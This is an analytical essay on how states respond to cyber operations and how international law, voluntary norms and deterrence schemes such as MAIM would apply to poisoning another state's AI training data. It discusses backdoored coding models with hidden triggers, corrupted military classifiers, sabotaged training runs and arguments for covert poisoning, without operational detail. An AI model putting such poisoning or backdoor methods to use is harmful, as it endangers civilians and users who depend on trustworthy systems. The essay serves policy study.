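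In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the understanding, but also that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. The understanding probably reinforced a limit that American pressure had already begun to establish, then became less effective as relations worsened.

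### SolarWinds and NotPetya

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malware in an update to Orion, a program that many organisations use to manage their networks. Customers installed the update because they trusted its maker, the American company SolarWinds. Security Magazine's *President Biden issues sanctions against Russia for cyberattacks, election interference* (2021) reports that Russia could then spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems.

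Many experts regarded the SolarWinds operation as ordinary spying. Chatham House's *The SolarWinds hack* found no sign at the time that the intruders had altered or deleted data. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith thought the United States had "no principled basis to complain", because it hacks foreign government networks every day. But Just Security's *Russia’s SolarWinds Operation and International Law* notes that two senators described the operation in terms of war.

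President Biden responded in April 2021 by expelling at least ten Russians, sanctioning six technology companies, and banning American financial institutions from buying rouble-denominated bonds, according to MSSP Alert's *U.S. Sanctions Russia*. The bond ban put pressure on the Russian state's borrowing, so it went further than routine sanctions on named people. The package also punished Russia for interfering in American elections, so it is impossible to say how much of it was for SolarWinds.

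Russian hackers had also broken into American government departments in 2014 and 2015. The Obama administration considered those break-ins traditional espionage and didn't retaliate, according to The Dispatch. The operation that led to the 2021 sanctions came from the same country and hit the same kind of target, but used a different method. According to Lawfare, the Treasury justified the sanctions by citing the operation's scale, Russia's history of reckless attacks and the danger to the world's technology suppliers. Relations with Russia had also deteriorated since 2015, so the method may not fully explain the harsher response.

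NotPetya did far more damage. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to distribute malware that made computers unusable. It quickly spread beyond Ukraine and crippled companies around the world. In February 2018 seven countries, including the United States and Britain, publicly blamed Russia. The United States sanctioned Russian intelligence agencies and officers in March and charged six officers in 2020. The response was fairly restrained for such widespread destruction, and it included nothing like the later ban on rouble bonds.

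### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, broke into American power grids and water plants. Officials believe it wants to be able to disrupt them if China invades Taiwan, according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, describes a broader Chinese effort to keep dormant access to critical systems, and concludes that American attempts to deter China haven't changed its behaviour.

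The Salt Typhoon hackers spied on phone companies in the United States and elsewhere, and reportedly broke into the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. The Biden administration sanctioned one Chinese company over the campaign in its last days in office. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, to protect a trade truce. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) adds that regulators had just voted to roll back the security rules for phone companies that Salt Typhoon had prompted. The administration had also made no public response to a spying campaign in which Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI model to do 80% to 90% of the work.

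President Trump and his staff have given China conflicting signals about which hacking the United States will accept. In 2025 a White House cybersecurity official said the United States had to communicate that both groups' activities were "not acceptable". Asked about Chinese hacking a month later, Trump replied, "That's the way the world works," according to CyberScoop. After meeting Xi in May 2026, he told reporters, "We spy like hell on them too." Asked about intrusions into infrastructure, he said, "Well, you don't know that," though he thought they were very possible.

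In August 2026 the Justice Department seized web domains belonging to two hacking platforms. CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026) reports that the department said the Chinese company running them served China's civilian intelligence agency and military. The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026) reports that two days later the department revised its statement to say that the prominent organisations it had named were targets. Such a correction makes the next accusation easier for China to dismiss.

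The old objection to commercial theft has survived better. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer it had accused of stealing intellectual property, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Punishing five companies is easier than punishing a security ministry, but the contrast with Salt Typhoon still fits the distinction officials drew in 2015.

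Another recent wave of attacks is less useful for working out which cyber operations states accept, because any response was part of a larger conflict. Ferren (2026), in *Changing China’s Cyber Calculus*, reports that after the United States and Iran had gone to war, hackers backed by Iran disrupted water utilities in at least 12 American states in July and reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days in August.

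### China's accusations

China accuses the United States of conduct much like Volt Typhoon's. On 27 August 2026 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the NSA had broken into China's National Time Service Center to prepare for large-scale sabotage. The centre keeps the country's official time, on which many systems depend. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) traces the charge to the security ministry's announcement of October 2025.

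Lin complained that the United States had never responded. He also called on it to help build a "peaceful, stable and mutually respectful" relationship in cyberspace, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and outsiders can't test the accusation. Whether or not it is true, China publicly accused the United States of preparing sabotage and isn't known to have done more than protest.

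Both governments therefore seem to tolerate the access the other has prepared, while calling it dangerous. American operations have disrupted some Chinese hacking campaigns, and China may have retaliated in secret, but neither government has openly treated the other's preparations as an attack. Nobody knows whether this tolerance would last once one of them used its access.

| Case | What the intruders did | Where | Open response |
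|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | Copied records | One government agency | No punishment of China |
| Commercial theft before 2015 | Copied trade secrets | Companies | Charges and threatened sanctions, then the understanding |
| SolarWinds | Altered a supplier's software in order to spy | Government and companies | Expulsions, sanctions and a bond ban |
| NotPetya | Disabled computers | Ukraine, then worldwide | Joint blame, sanctions and charges |
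| Volt Typhoon | Kept access for later use | Power and water systems | Condemnation and disruption of hacking networks |
| Salt Typhoon | Copied communications | Phone companies | One company sanctioned, further sanctions halted |

### Which differences matter

The difference between reading and altering data explains why the OPM breach went unpunished and NotPetya was punished. SolarWinds fits less well, because it was punished even though the intruders apparently didn't alter their victims' data. They had altered the supplier's software to get in, though, and the Treasury objected to the risk this created for everyone who relied on such suppliers. A state that changes a widely used product may therefore be punished even if it only wants to read. Commercial theft doesn't fit at all, since it was punished when the thieves had only copied data.

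The reaction to commercial theft is easier to explain by who was targeted. American officials accepted that China would spy on their government but objected when it stole from companies to benefit Chinese competitors. The Salt Typhoon hackers mostly escaped punishment even though they broke into private companies. These were phone companies, which carry officials' calls, so a spy would see them as a route to government secrets.

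Russia's break-ins of 2014 and 2015 were more precisely targeted than SolarWinds, which helps explain why the United States punished Russia only for SolarWinds. The OPM theft is consistent with this, because although it affected 22 million people, the hackers took all the records from one agency. Salt Typhoon is a counterexample, since it reached many phone companies in several countries and the United States still halted its sanctions.

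Reversibility predicts very little about which operations states accept. The United States accepted the theft of fingerprints, which nobody can replace, but officials call Volt Typhoon's presence in a power company's network unacceptable even though defenders can in principle remove it. Reversibility may matter more when an operation causes damage, but none of these cases allows a good comparison between temporary and permanent damage.

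A government can't openly punish an operation that it keeps secret, so public exposure usually has to come first. FireEye argues that reports of Chinese hacking in 2013 gave American officials the political support to confront China. However, exposure doesn't guarantee punishment. Salt Typhoon was widely publicized and its reported victims included the president, but his administration still put trade ahead of punishing China.

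The US response to Salt Typhoon seems to have depended more on what the United States would lose by retaliating than on what the hackers did. The United States wanted China to keep exporting rare earths, minerals that many industries need. Axios cites an expert who says that earlier administrations also softened their stance on China during economic negotiations. Russia had much less economic leverage over the United States in 2021. An attacker who studied only the type of operation might mistake a response that depended on a trade deal for a permanent rule.

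### Where AI tampering would fall

Seeding the open web with poisoned text resembles propaganda more than hacking, because the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Western governments have responded to the Pravda network with exposure and sanctions, and would probably respond similarly to other text that only slants a model's answers. China might react more strongly. Martin reports that Chen Yixin, its minister of state security, put the threat to political and ideological security first when he listed six major AI risks in September 2026.

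If the planted text carried a backdoor that could damage computers, NotPetya would be a closer comparison, because the harm could reach countries that had no part in the dispute. Several victims could then jointly blame the attacker, as seven governments did for NotPetya in 2018.

A military classifier is a model that sorts what a sensor detects, for example into friendly and enemy vehicles. Corrupting one would affect a government target and might affect only one army, two features that make acceptance more likely. But it would alter the system, probably so that it failed in a war. This makes it similar to Volt Typhoon, whose access the United States has condemned but largely tolerated. A government that found the corruption in peacetime might repair the classifier quietly, since complaining publicly would reveal to its enemies that the weapon had been unreliable. These cases offer little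 guidance on how a government would respond if people had already died.

A backdoor in a commercial coding model would be the hardest of the four to excuse. The model might write software for banks, hospitals and ministries, so the attacker would be exploiting a trusted supplier to reach thousands of civilian customers. SolarWinds is the nearest precedent, and a government that felt free to retaliate would probably respond at least as strongly to a backdoored model. SolarWinds' customers could remove the corrupted update and inspect their networks, but developers can't yet prove that a model has no backdoor.

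The attacker might choose a trigger that appeared only in one ministry's files and argue that the operation was precise. SolarWinds suggests this argument wouldn't help much. Russia spied on only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, a small fraction of those that had installed the update, but the United States still objected to the risk to everyone else.

Spoiling a training run would usually hurt only one company. The Obama–Xi understanding concerns theft, so it wouldn't cover this kind of sabotage. But when Attorney General Eric Holder announced the 2014 charges over copied documents, he said the administration would not tolerate any nation that tried to "illegally sabotage American companies". A government that described copying in those terms would find it hard to ignore the sabotage of a training run.

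The attacker could reply that frontier AI is a military technology and therefore a fair target. Segal and Laskai warned that the 2015 understanding might not cover companies whose products have both civilian and military uses, and leading AI developers are clearly such companies. For sabotage that caused a delay of a few days or weeks, criminal charges and sanctions on companies seem the most likely punishment, if the victim discovered the sabotage at all. None of these cases is a close precedent for a delay that threatened a country's lead in AI.

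Developers have a better excuse for tampering when they corrupt only what thieves take. Segal and Laskai recommended in 2018 that companies consider planting fake files on their networks for hackers to steal, well before American agencies gave advice about altering answers in 2026.

### How spying can turn into tampering

A spy who wants to copy a developer's training data and a saboteur who wants to corrupt it start in the same way. Each steals an employee's password, explores the network, finds the data and installs a program for getting back in later. They differ only at the last step, when the spy copies the files and the saboteur changes them. Until then, the government that sent the intruder may not have decided which it wants, and if the stolen account can edit the data, a spy can switch to sabotage without breaking into anything else.

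Some of the break-ins FireEye studied were just as ambiguous. In autumn 2015 a group entered an American aerospace company's network, explored it and collected passwords, but the investigators didn't see any data leave. Another group broke into a software company in 2012, returned in 2014 to package files it probably meant to steal, and came back in 2016 only to look. An AI developer that found such an intruder would know that someone had access, but not what they would do with it next.

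The choice of target sometimes reveals an intruder's purpose. A water plant holds few secrets worth stealing, so a foreign intelligence service that stays in its network for years probably has a purpose other than spying. An AI developer holds very valuable secrets, so a saboteur in its network could pass for a spy.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 foreign intrusions into AI developers are meant for tampering and the rest for spying, and that the two look the same until the intruder changes a file. A government that punished every intruder as a saboteur would be wrong 95 times out of 100, while one that treated every intruder as a spy would miss all five saboteurs. Partial clues help only a little. If saboteurs were three times as likely as spies to study the data filters, seeing an intruder do so would raise the chance of tampering from 5% to about 14%.

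After the SolarWinds hack, American officials worried that Russia could use its access to disrupt systems. An article in Lawfare suggested that the United States might still deter Russia from weaponizing the access it had gained by spying. A government could then tolerate the spying and reserve its threats for disruption. This approach suits power grids because people notice a blackout. But an intruder who poisons a dataset causes nothing so visible, and the victim may learn of the change only after training and releasing the model.

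Developers could make spying easier to distinguish from tampering by separating permission to read data from permission to change it. A spy who only needed to read the data would then have less reason to seek permission to change it, and an intruder who did seek it would look more suspicious. But a careful intelligence service might acquire both permissions in case its government later wanted to change the data.

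## Does international law forbid poisoning another state's training data?

No rule of international law deals specifically with data poisoning, and some ways of doing it probably break no binding rule. An operation is more likely to be illegal if the attacker breaks into a computer, the poisoned model causes physical damage, or the operation is used to pressure a government. States also disagree about how sovereignty applies to computer networks, so France could consider an operation illegal when Britain did not.

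In a hypothetical case, intelligence officers from State A post thousands of documents on public websites. The documents end up in an open dataset, which a laboratory in State B uses to train a coding model. The model learns to write insecure code when a particular trigger appears. Banks, hospitals and ministries in State B use the model, as do companies in other countries. The officers never break into a computer. In a second version, they break into the laboratory's network and alter its private copy of the data.

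### Use of force

The United Nations Charter bars states from using or threatening force against one another, except with the other state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

In 2024 the American law professors Corn and Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully poison the data that China uses to develop AI. They thought poisoning was unlikely to count as a use of force. Many scholars argue that Stuxnet was a use of force, but it broke machines, and even then no state called it one. In the example, nothing breaks when State A's officers post their documents, and insecure code injures nobody by itself. State B would have a stronger case that State A had used force if State A later used the backdoor to shut down hospital equipment and patients died.

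Corn and Jensen also considered whether the United States could justify poisoning as a response to China's AI programme. They concluded that developing AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack, so self-defence wouldn't apply. In most cases China's research doesn't breach any other legal obligation to the United States either. That rules out countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal but that a state may commit to make another state stop breaking the law. State A therefore can't justify its operation as a response to State B's progress, and the operation has to be lawful in its own right.

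### Prohibited intervention

A state may not coerce another over matters that international law leaves each state to decide for itself, such as its political system or economic policy. Lawyers call these matters the *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain. An operation breaks the rule only if it is coercive and concerns the reserved domain.

Corn and Jensen focus mainly on what the attacker intends to achieve by corrupting the data. Poisoning could be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a power that the law protects. Whether the data is public or private may help show that the reserved domain is involved, but it has little to do with coercion. They would judge each operation separately, because there is little state practice to go by.

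Kurosaki (2026), a Japanese professor of international law, sees even less chance of a violation. He argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that secretly manipulating training data doesn't take away a government's freedom to choose its policies. On this view, State A hasn't intervened, because State B's government doesn't know about the backdoor and goes on making decisions as before. State B would have a stronger argument under Corn and Jensen's wording. It could claim that State A had deprived it of control over a national AI programme, especially if the government owned the laboratory.

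State A would be in a weaker legal position if it revealed the backdoor and threatened to use it unless State B changed a policy. The African Union's position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, is that threats can be coercive and that attempted coercion is illegal even if it fails. A model with a secret loyalty that steered a ministry's decisions would be harder to classify, because the ministry's choices would no longer be its own but nobody there would feel pressured.

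### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory. States disagree about whether a cyber operation can violate it without using force or coercion. Kurosaki sorts their positions into three groups, and the last two columns of the table show how each position applies to the example.

| View | Held by | Poison posted on public websites | Data altered after a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
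| Any unauthorised access to computer systems on a state's territory is a violation | France, African Union | Probably no violation | Violation as soon as the intruders enter |
| Only certain harmful effects make an operation a violation | Japan, most Western states | Violation only if State B can show such effects | Violation only if State B can show such effects |
| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule in cyberspace | Britain | No violation | No violation |

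The United States has avoided choosing. In 2021 it said only that a cyber operation may break international law "in certain circumstances".

The middle position comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert guide to the law of cyber operations. It requires physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with work that only governments do, such as running elections. State B could argue that a backdoored model is defective from the moment it learns the backdoor. But Kurosaki points out that nobody can demonstrate the defect until it appears, which may take years. The rule would then help State B only after the harm was done.

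Kurosaki concludes that the strictest view suits data poisoning best, because the violation occurs when the intruder enters. That is true of the second version of the example, but the test is unauthorised access, and nobody needs special permission to post a comment on a public page. Buying expired domain names to poison an image dataset doesn't involve entering anyone's network either, so even the strictest view probably wouldn't cover either method. The website could also be in a third country, in which case nothing would happen on State B's territory until its own laboratory downloaded the data.

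The three positions follow the interests of the states that hold them. The African Union's 55 members have mostly been targets of hacking, so a strict rule would protect them more than it would restrict them. Britain and the United States have powerful intelligence agencies that enter foreign networks without damaging them, and the same rule would make that illegal. Both now describe AI as a vital national asset. The American-led Pax Silica initiative, launched in December 2025, commits its 24 signatories to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Kurosaki calls this a paradox, because the legal positions that let these governments spy also leave their own AI unprotected.

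These positions also limit how a victim may respond, because a state may take countermeasures only against a violation. The victim could still resort to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as sanctions and expulsions. It could also plead necessity, but that requires a grave and imminent danger, which is hard to establish for a backdoor that hasn't done anything yet. Kurosaki gives the example of a military trial that Britain hosted in April 2023, in which American, British and Australian drones worked together while their AI models were retrained in flight. If a rival had poisoned that system, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the attack a violation of sovereignty.

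Kurosaki expects the law to move towards the strictest view. Customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, develops when states behave consistently and believe the law requires that behaviour. In 2024 Austria extended the strict view to industrial spying, and Kurosaki asks why the law should treat a laboratory's training systems differently from a chipmaker's computer systems. But a majority of states can't create customary law by declaring it, and the states with the most skilled hackers still enter one another's networks. Kurosaki's forecast depends on whether Britain and the United States come to value protection more than their freedom to spy.

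### The law of armed conflict

Once a war begins, the law of armed conflict requires both sides to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Most of these duties apply only to an "attack", and states disagree about when a cyber operation counts as one.

*US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* (Bobenrieth and Watts, 2024) compares the main positions on what counts as an attack. Israel requires physical damage. France also counts an operation that stops a system from providing its intended service, even temporarily. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data isn't an "object" that a state can attack, because it is intangible, but they agreed that corrupting data is an attack if physical destruction is foreseeable. The US Defense Department's manual excludes operations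 whose effects are only temporary or reversible, and allows them against civilians when they are militarily necessary.

Suppose State A poisoned the training data during a war. Israel's view is that making a coding model write insecure code wouldn't be an attack unless physical damage followed. On France's view, it would depend on whether a model that still writes code, but badly, is providing its intended service. Poisoning a model that controlled hospital equipment would be an attack on almost any view if State A could foresee that patients would die.

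If a weapon whose AI was trained on poisoned data hit civilians, both the army that fired it and the state that poisoned the data might be responsible. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik proposes that responsibility should pass to whoever tampered with the AI if they could have foreseen the harm.

But an attacker would usually plant the poison before the war. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the law is weakest here. The law of armed conflict applies from the start of a conflict, and harm during the war doesn't bring earlier preparations under it. Lawyers could judge State A's decision to supply a rare trigger during the war, but if an everyday event triggered the poison, State A might do nothing during the war that they could judge. White thinks human rights law could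 restrict some poisoning that foreseeably affects civilians. But that law applies only partly to what a state does abroad, and it focuses on harm to individuals.

White also writes that Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, concluded that data poisoning falls into a legal gap. If this refers to her December 2025 post for Articles of War, *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the summary is misleading. Bobenrieth was reporting on a panel about AI-enabled cyber operations in wartime, and she mentioned poisoning only as a danger to a state's own AI. The panel thought commanders should watch for signs of unintended behavior in their systems. It concluded that AI makes existing duties more complex without changing how the law applies, and she wrote that for now the question is "not where the law is lacking". White and the panel don't really contradict each other, since the panel was discussing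 war and White is mainly worried about what happens before it.

### The argument for poisoning military AI

Corn and Jensen conclude that the United States could use "carefully crafted precision tools" to slow China's AI development without breaking international law. They compare sabotage to espionage because they can't identify a rule that makes either illegal in itself. They add that they are "not advocating" such operations. *“Attacking” Big Data* (Corn and Jensen 2023), a longer book chapter, also considers sovereignty and necessity and reaches a similar conclusion.

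State A would struggle to target one laboratory without breaking into its network. Poison on public websites requires no break-in, but it can also reach developers in friendly countries. Breaking in to alter the laboratory's private data reduces that risk, but it violates sovereignty on the strictest view.

Aaron Conti, another US Army lawyer, argues in Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should poison rivals' military AI in peacetime. This would be covert action under Title 50, the part of American law on war and national defence, so the president would have to formally approve the operation and notify Congress. Conti gives the example of corrupting the data for a drone's recognition system so that it is more likely to misidentify American vehicles. He says that using an engineer who secretly works for the United States would be the most effective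 way to do this, but also the most difficult and dangerous.

Poisoning is attractive because it takes few resources, while finding and repairing it takes many. Even the suspicion of poisoning could help the United States, because an adversary's commanders might go back to slower human decisions if they distrusted their targeting software. Conti wants planners to follow the main principles of the law of armed conflict as a matter of policy, although those principles don't legally apply in peacetime. Under this policy, the United States would poison only systems with a military purpose and choose triggers that appear only in clearly defined military situations.

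Conti concedes several risks:

- **Retaliation.** Rivals could do the same to the United States, which is especially vulnerable because its armed forces use open, commercial and foreign data.
- **Civilian deaths.** A rival might keep using a damaged system. If the system then killed civilians, the rival could blame the United States.
- **Loss of trust.** Poisoning could weaken confidence in AI around the world.

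Conti thinks that protecting the country and its troops justifies these risks if the government supervises the operations carefully. However, Title 50 only gives an American agency permission under American law, so it can't make an operation lawful internationally. Some experiments also suggest that an attacker would have less control over triggers than the safeguards require.

### White's objection and the Martens Clause

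White argues that data poisoning differs from traditional sabotage in ways that matter to the law. Spoiling an armoured vehicle's petrol does limited harm to civilians, and the harm soon becomes visible. Poisoned data may do nothing for years. Armies and civilians also share and reuse datasets, so poisoned data meant for a weapon could spread to a hospital or an aid agency. Hershkovitz describes a 2018 study in which small, targeted changes to medical data misled a model concerned with warfarin, a blood thinner. Such errors in a real hospital could kill patients.

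White also says that poison can be difficult or impossible to remove completely. Experiments only partly support this, because training on clean data removed some backdoors almost completely. But even if State A told State B exactly what it had done, State B might still be unable to prove that its model was clean.

White looks for a limit in the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience when no treaty covers a situation in war. White would ask whether the attacker could foresee harm to civilians, whether civilians depend on the affected systems, and whether anyone could control or reverse the damage. State A's operation does badly on all three, because hospitals use the coding model and State A can't recall the documents once developers have copied them. Poisoning a recognition system that only one army uses would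 be easier to defend.

The clause is a weak basis for a prohibition, as White largely accepts. On the traditional view, it belongs to the law of armed conflict and has no force in peacetime. White replies that its text refers to "cases not covered" by existing rules, and that the International Court of Justice turned to it when considering the legality of nuclear weapons. Even if that argument succeeds, lawyers disagree about what the clause means, and it doesn't provide precise rules or help with attribution or enforcement. White thinks it is valuable because it gives governments a principled reason for restraint before a war and shows the problem with treating war and peace as completely separate.

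### Voluntary rules

Governments have also agreed on norms that aren't legally binding. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations adopted 11 of them for the use of information technology. Under the one closest to data poisoning, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm I*, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain for technology products and seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions".

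A backdoor in State B's coding model fits that description well. Text that only makes a model less capable fits less well because it adds no hidden function. It still corrupts something that went into the product, though State A might reply that the norm concerns finished products and that a collection of web pages isn't one.

The norms have wide support. The General Assembly welcomed them without a vote, and two UN groups acknowledged states' commitment to them in 2021, according to *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. Kastelic found no state on record as explicitly opposing them. States reaffirmed them during talks that ended in July 2025. But Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua questioned whether voluntary norms were effective, and some governments wanted a binding treaty. Proposals for new norms on subjects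 such as AI didn't win enough support to be included in the final report. A permanent UN forum took over the discussion in 2026.

It is hard to show that the supply-chain norm has changed anyone's behaviour. Russia altered suppliers' software in two of the most damaging operations, NotPetya and SolarWinds, which came two and five years after the norm appeared. The norm may have discouraged other operations that nobody knows about.

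The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of experts, proposed a more specific rule in its November 2019 final report. Under this rule, nobody should tamper with products "in development and production" if this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. The commission explained that someone can insert a weakness during design and that a long time may pass before anyone uses it, which is close to a description of a backdoor in a model.

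The rule has a large exception for targeted operations that pose little risk to cyberspace as a whole, such as altering a few devices for military espionage. Poisoning one army's recognition system would probably fall within the exception, but a backdoor in a popular coding model probably wouldn't. Global Partners Digital (2019), a digital rights group, objected that the stability condition could allow harmful tampering and asked the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace to remove it. The commission kept the condition in its *Advancing Cyberstability Final Report Fact Sheet* (2019). The commission could not bind governments, and the SolarWinds operation followed within about a year.

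In 2017 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, proposed a narrower rule, under which G20 governments would promise not to manipulate the data and algorithms of financial institutions. The rule would still let states spy on banks. The researchers expected governments to accept it because every major economy depends on reliable financial records. The G20's finance ministers warned that year about the malicious use of technology against financial services, but they didn't adopt the rule. There is no good evidence that the proposal changed what states do.

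The proposed rule would protect a bank's fraud-detection model but not State B's coding model. A similar promise covering AI training data might be harder to obtain. A government that corrupts bank records risks a crisis that spreads to its own economy, but it may expect to benefit if a rival's AI gets worse. Shared public datasets are the most promising place to start such a promise, because poisoned data in them could also reach the attacker's own developers.

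### Lawful acts that states punish, and illegal acts they tolerate

Even if State A broke no rule, State B wouldn't have to tolerate the poisoning. It could expel diplomats or restrict trade, as long as those measures broke no rule either. Kurosaki notes that allies can also impose sanctions and bring charges under their own laws. But unless State A has broken a rule, they can't easily respond together with measures that would normally be illegal.

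States also tolerate conduct that some of them consider illegal. The African Union holds that any state that breaks into a foreign network to spy violates sovereignty, but governments usually respond to such spying with restraint. Their restraint doesn't necessarily make the spying legal. Kurosaki cites the International Court of Justice, which reasoned in Nicaragua's case against the United States that a customary rule weakens when a state claims the right to do what the rule forbids, but not when the state breaks the rule and denies it. China denied stealing the American personnel records, and Russia denied the SolarWinds operation.

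States could therefore poison one another's models for years, deny it every time, and meet little resistance, yet never gain a legal right to do so. A government's open claim to such a right would matter more. Conti's post gives only the author's own views, so it doesn't count as such a claim.

A victim deciding whether to call poisoning illegal also has to consider its own future operations. The accusation could justify countermeasures, but it would be awkward if the victim wanted to poison its rival's models too. If the first operation was lawful, a similar response would generally be lawful as well, but if it was illegal, the response would have to meet the conditions for countermeasures: it must be proportionate, aim to make the rival stop, and be reversible as far as possible. A hidden backdoor fits the last two conditions poorly, because a rival that doesn't know about it has no reason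 to change its behaviour, and the victim may be unable to remove it once the dispute is over.

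## Would open threats of sabotage deter rivals or provoke them?

An open threat of sabotage would deter a state only if the state believed that sabotage could stop its AI project, and covert tampering could probably only delay it. The best-known proposal for such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Its critics doubt that governments could stop a determined rival or know when to act, and worry that the threats could lead to nuclear war.

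### How the scheme is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would have good reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before it was finished. The rival might lose control of the AI, which would endanger every country, or might keep control and use it to develop weapons that made other states' nuclear forces useless. Other states would feel threatened in either case. If every government expected sabotage, none would dare try to dominate the others through AI.

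They compare this with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. An important difference is that nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that has already happened, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project in advance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts this difference and likens MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme.

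A state would respond to a threatening project in steps, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an escalation ladder. It would first spy on the rival's laboratories, then turn to covert sabotage, such as poisoning data and degrading training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last resort.

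To keep the scheme stable, governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other and discuss which projects they considered intolerable. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals inspect the sites. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals lost all hope of disrupting them.

### Sabotage or the threat of sabotage?

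Hendrycks and colleagues have described the central idea both as preventive sabotage and as a threat of sabotage meant to deter. According to the summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post in which Hendrycks introduced the paper, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In a later version of the summary, states threaten sabotage as a deterrent, but the abstract of that later version still describes bids for dominance being "met with preventive sabotage".

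The change was only partial. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written by the same three men and published in the week of the launch, already described rivals "threatening sabotage". *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, predicted that rivals would "threaten or employ" sabotage. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote mostly about threats, but still expected states to disrupt a project whenever they saw it as an imminent danger.

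A government that sabotages a rival's AI project preventively can work in secret, and it succeeds if the project fails. This approach would justify poisoning the rival's training data as soon as the project looked dangerous. A government that relies on threats has to make them known and would hold poisoning in reserve. It succeeds only if it never has to carry out the threats.

The paper also both predicts that states will follow MAIM by default and recommends that they make it more stable, as *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, points out. A government could accept the prediction and start sabotaging its rivals, but ignore the measures meant to prevent a crisis.

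### A public threat and a hidden weapon

Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge". They also favour cyberattacks that leave few signs, because these would cause less diplomatic trouble than missiles. These aims are hard to combine, because a rival can't learn from an attack it doesn't know about, but can defend itself once it knows how the attack works.

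A government could make a general threat of sabotage without revealing its methods. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this can deter developers even if they never identify the saboteur, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. But the rival would have to believe the threat without proof. The government might not know how strong its threat was either, since an outsider who poisons public data can't tell whether the developer used that data.

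Demonstrating a backdoor would make the threat of sabotage more believable, but would also weaken it, because the rival would learn what to look for and remove. A nuclear test, by contrast, shows that a bomb works without making it much easier to defend against.

Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival would have to notice the sabotage and recognise it as a warning, and it would do neither if its engineers blamed the failed training run on bad hardware. The saboteur could privately admit what it had done, but it would then lose the deniability that made covert sabotage attractive.

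A deterrent threat also implies a promise not to attack if the rival complies. Anonymous sabotage makes this promise hard to believe. A government that slowed its AI programme might keep finding poisoned data, left over from an earlier operation or planted by someone else, and conclude that slowing down had gained it nothing.

The saboteur could easily be a third country. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. If Russia poisoned an American model, the United States might blame China and retaliate. Deterrence may not require attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but a victim still needs it to avoid retaliating against the wrong country.

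### Where would the line be?

The clearest red line Hendrycks has proposed is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. He expects a recursion to last for months and be visible to rivals. David Abecassis questions this in *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He thinks a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, and that even if it didn't, waiting until it began would leave almost no room for error.

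Drawing the line earlier creates other problems. A model built to program well will probably also be better at AI research, so a ban on dangerous progress would also cover much ordinary progress. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. Abecassis also expects developers to approach any line through small advances, none of which would seem serious enough to justify an attack.

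Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that AI's crucial role in AI engineering could be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps building better AI. If so, developers are already moving towards full automation without any obvious moment at which a rival would have to act.

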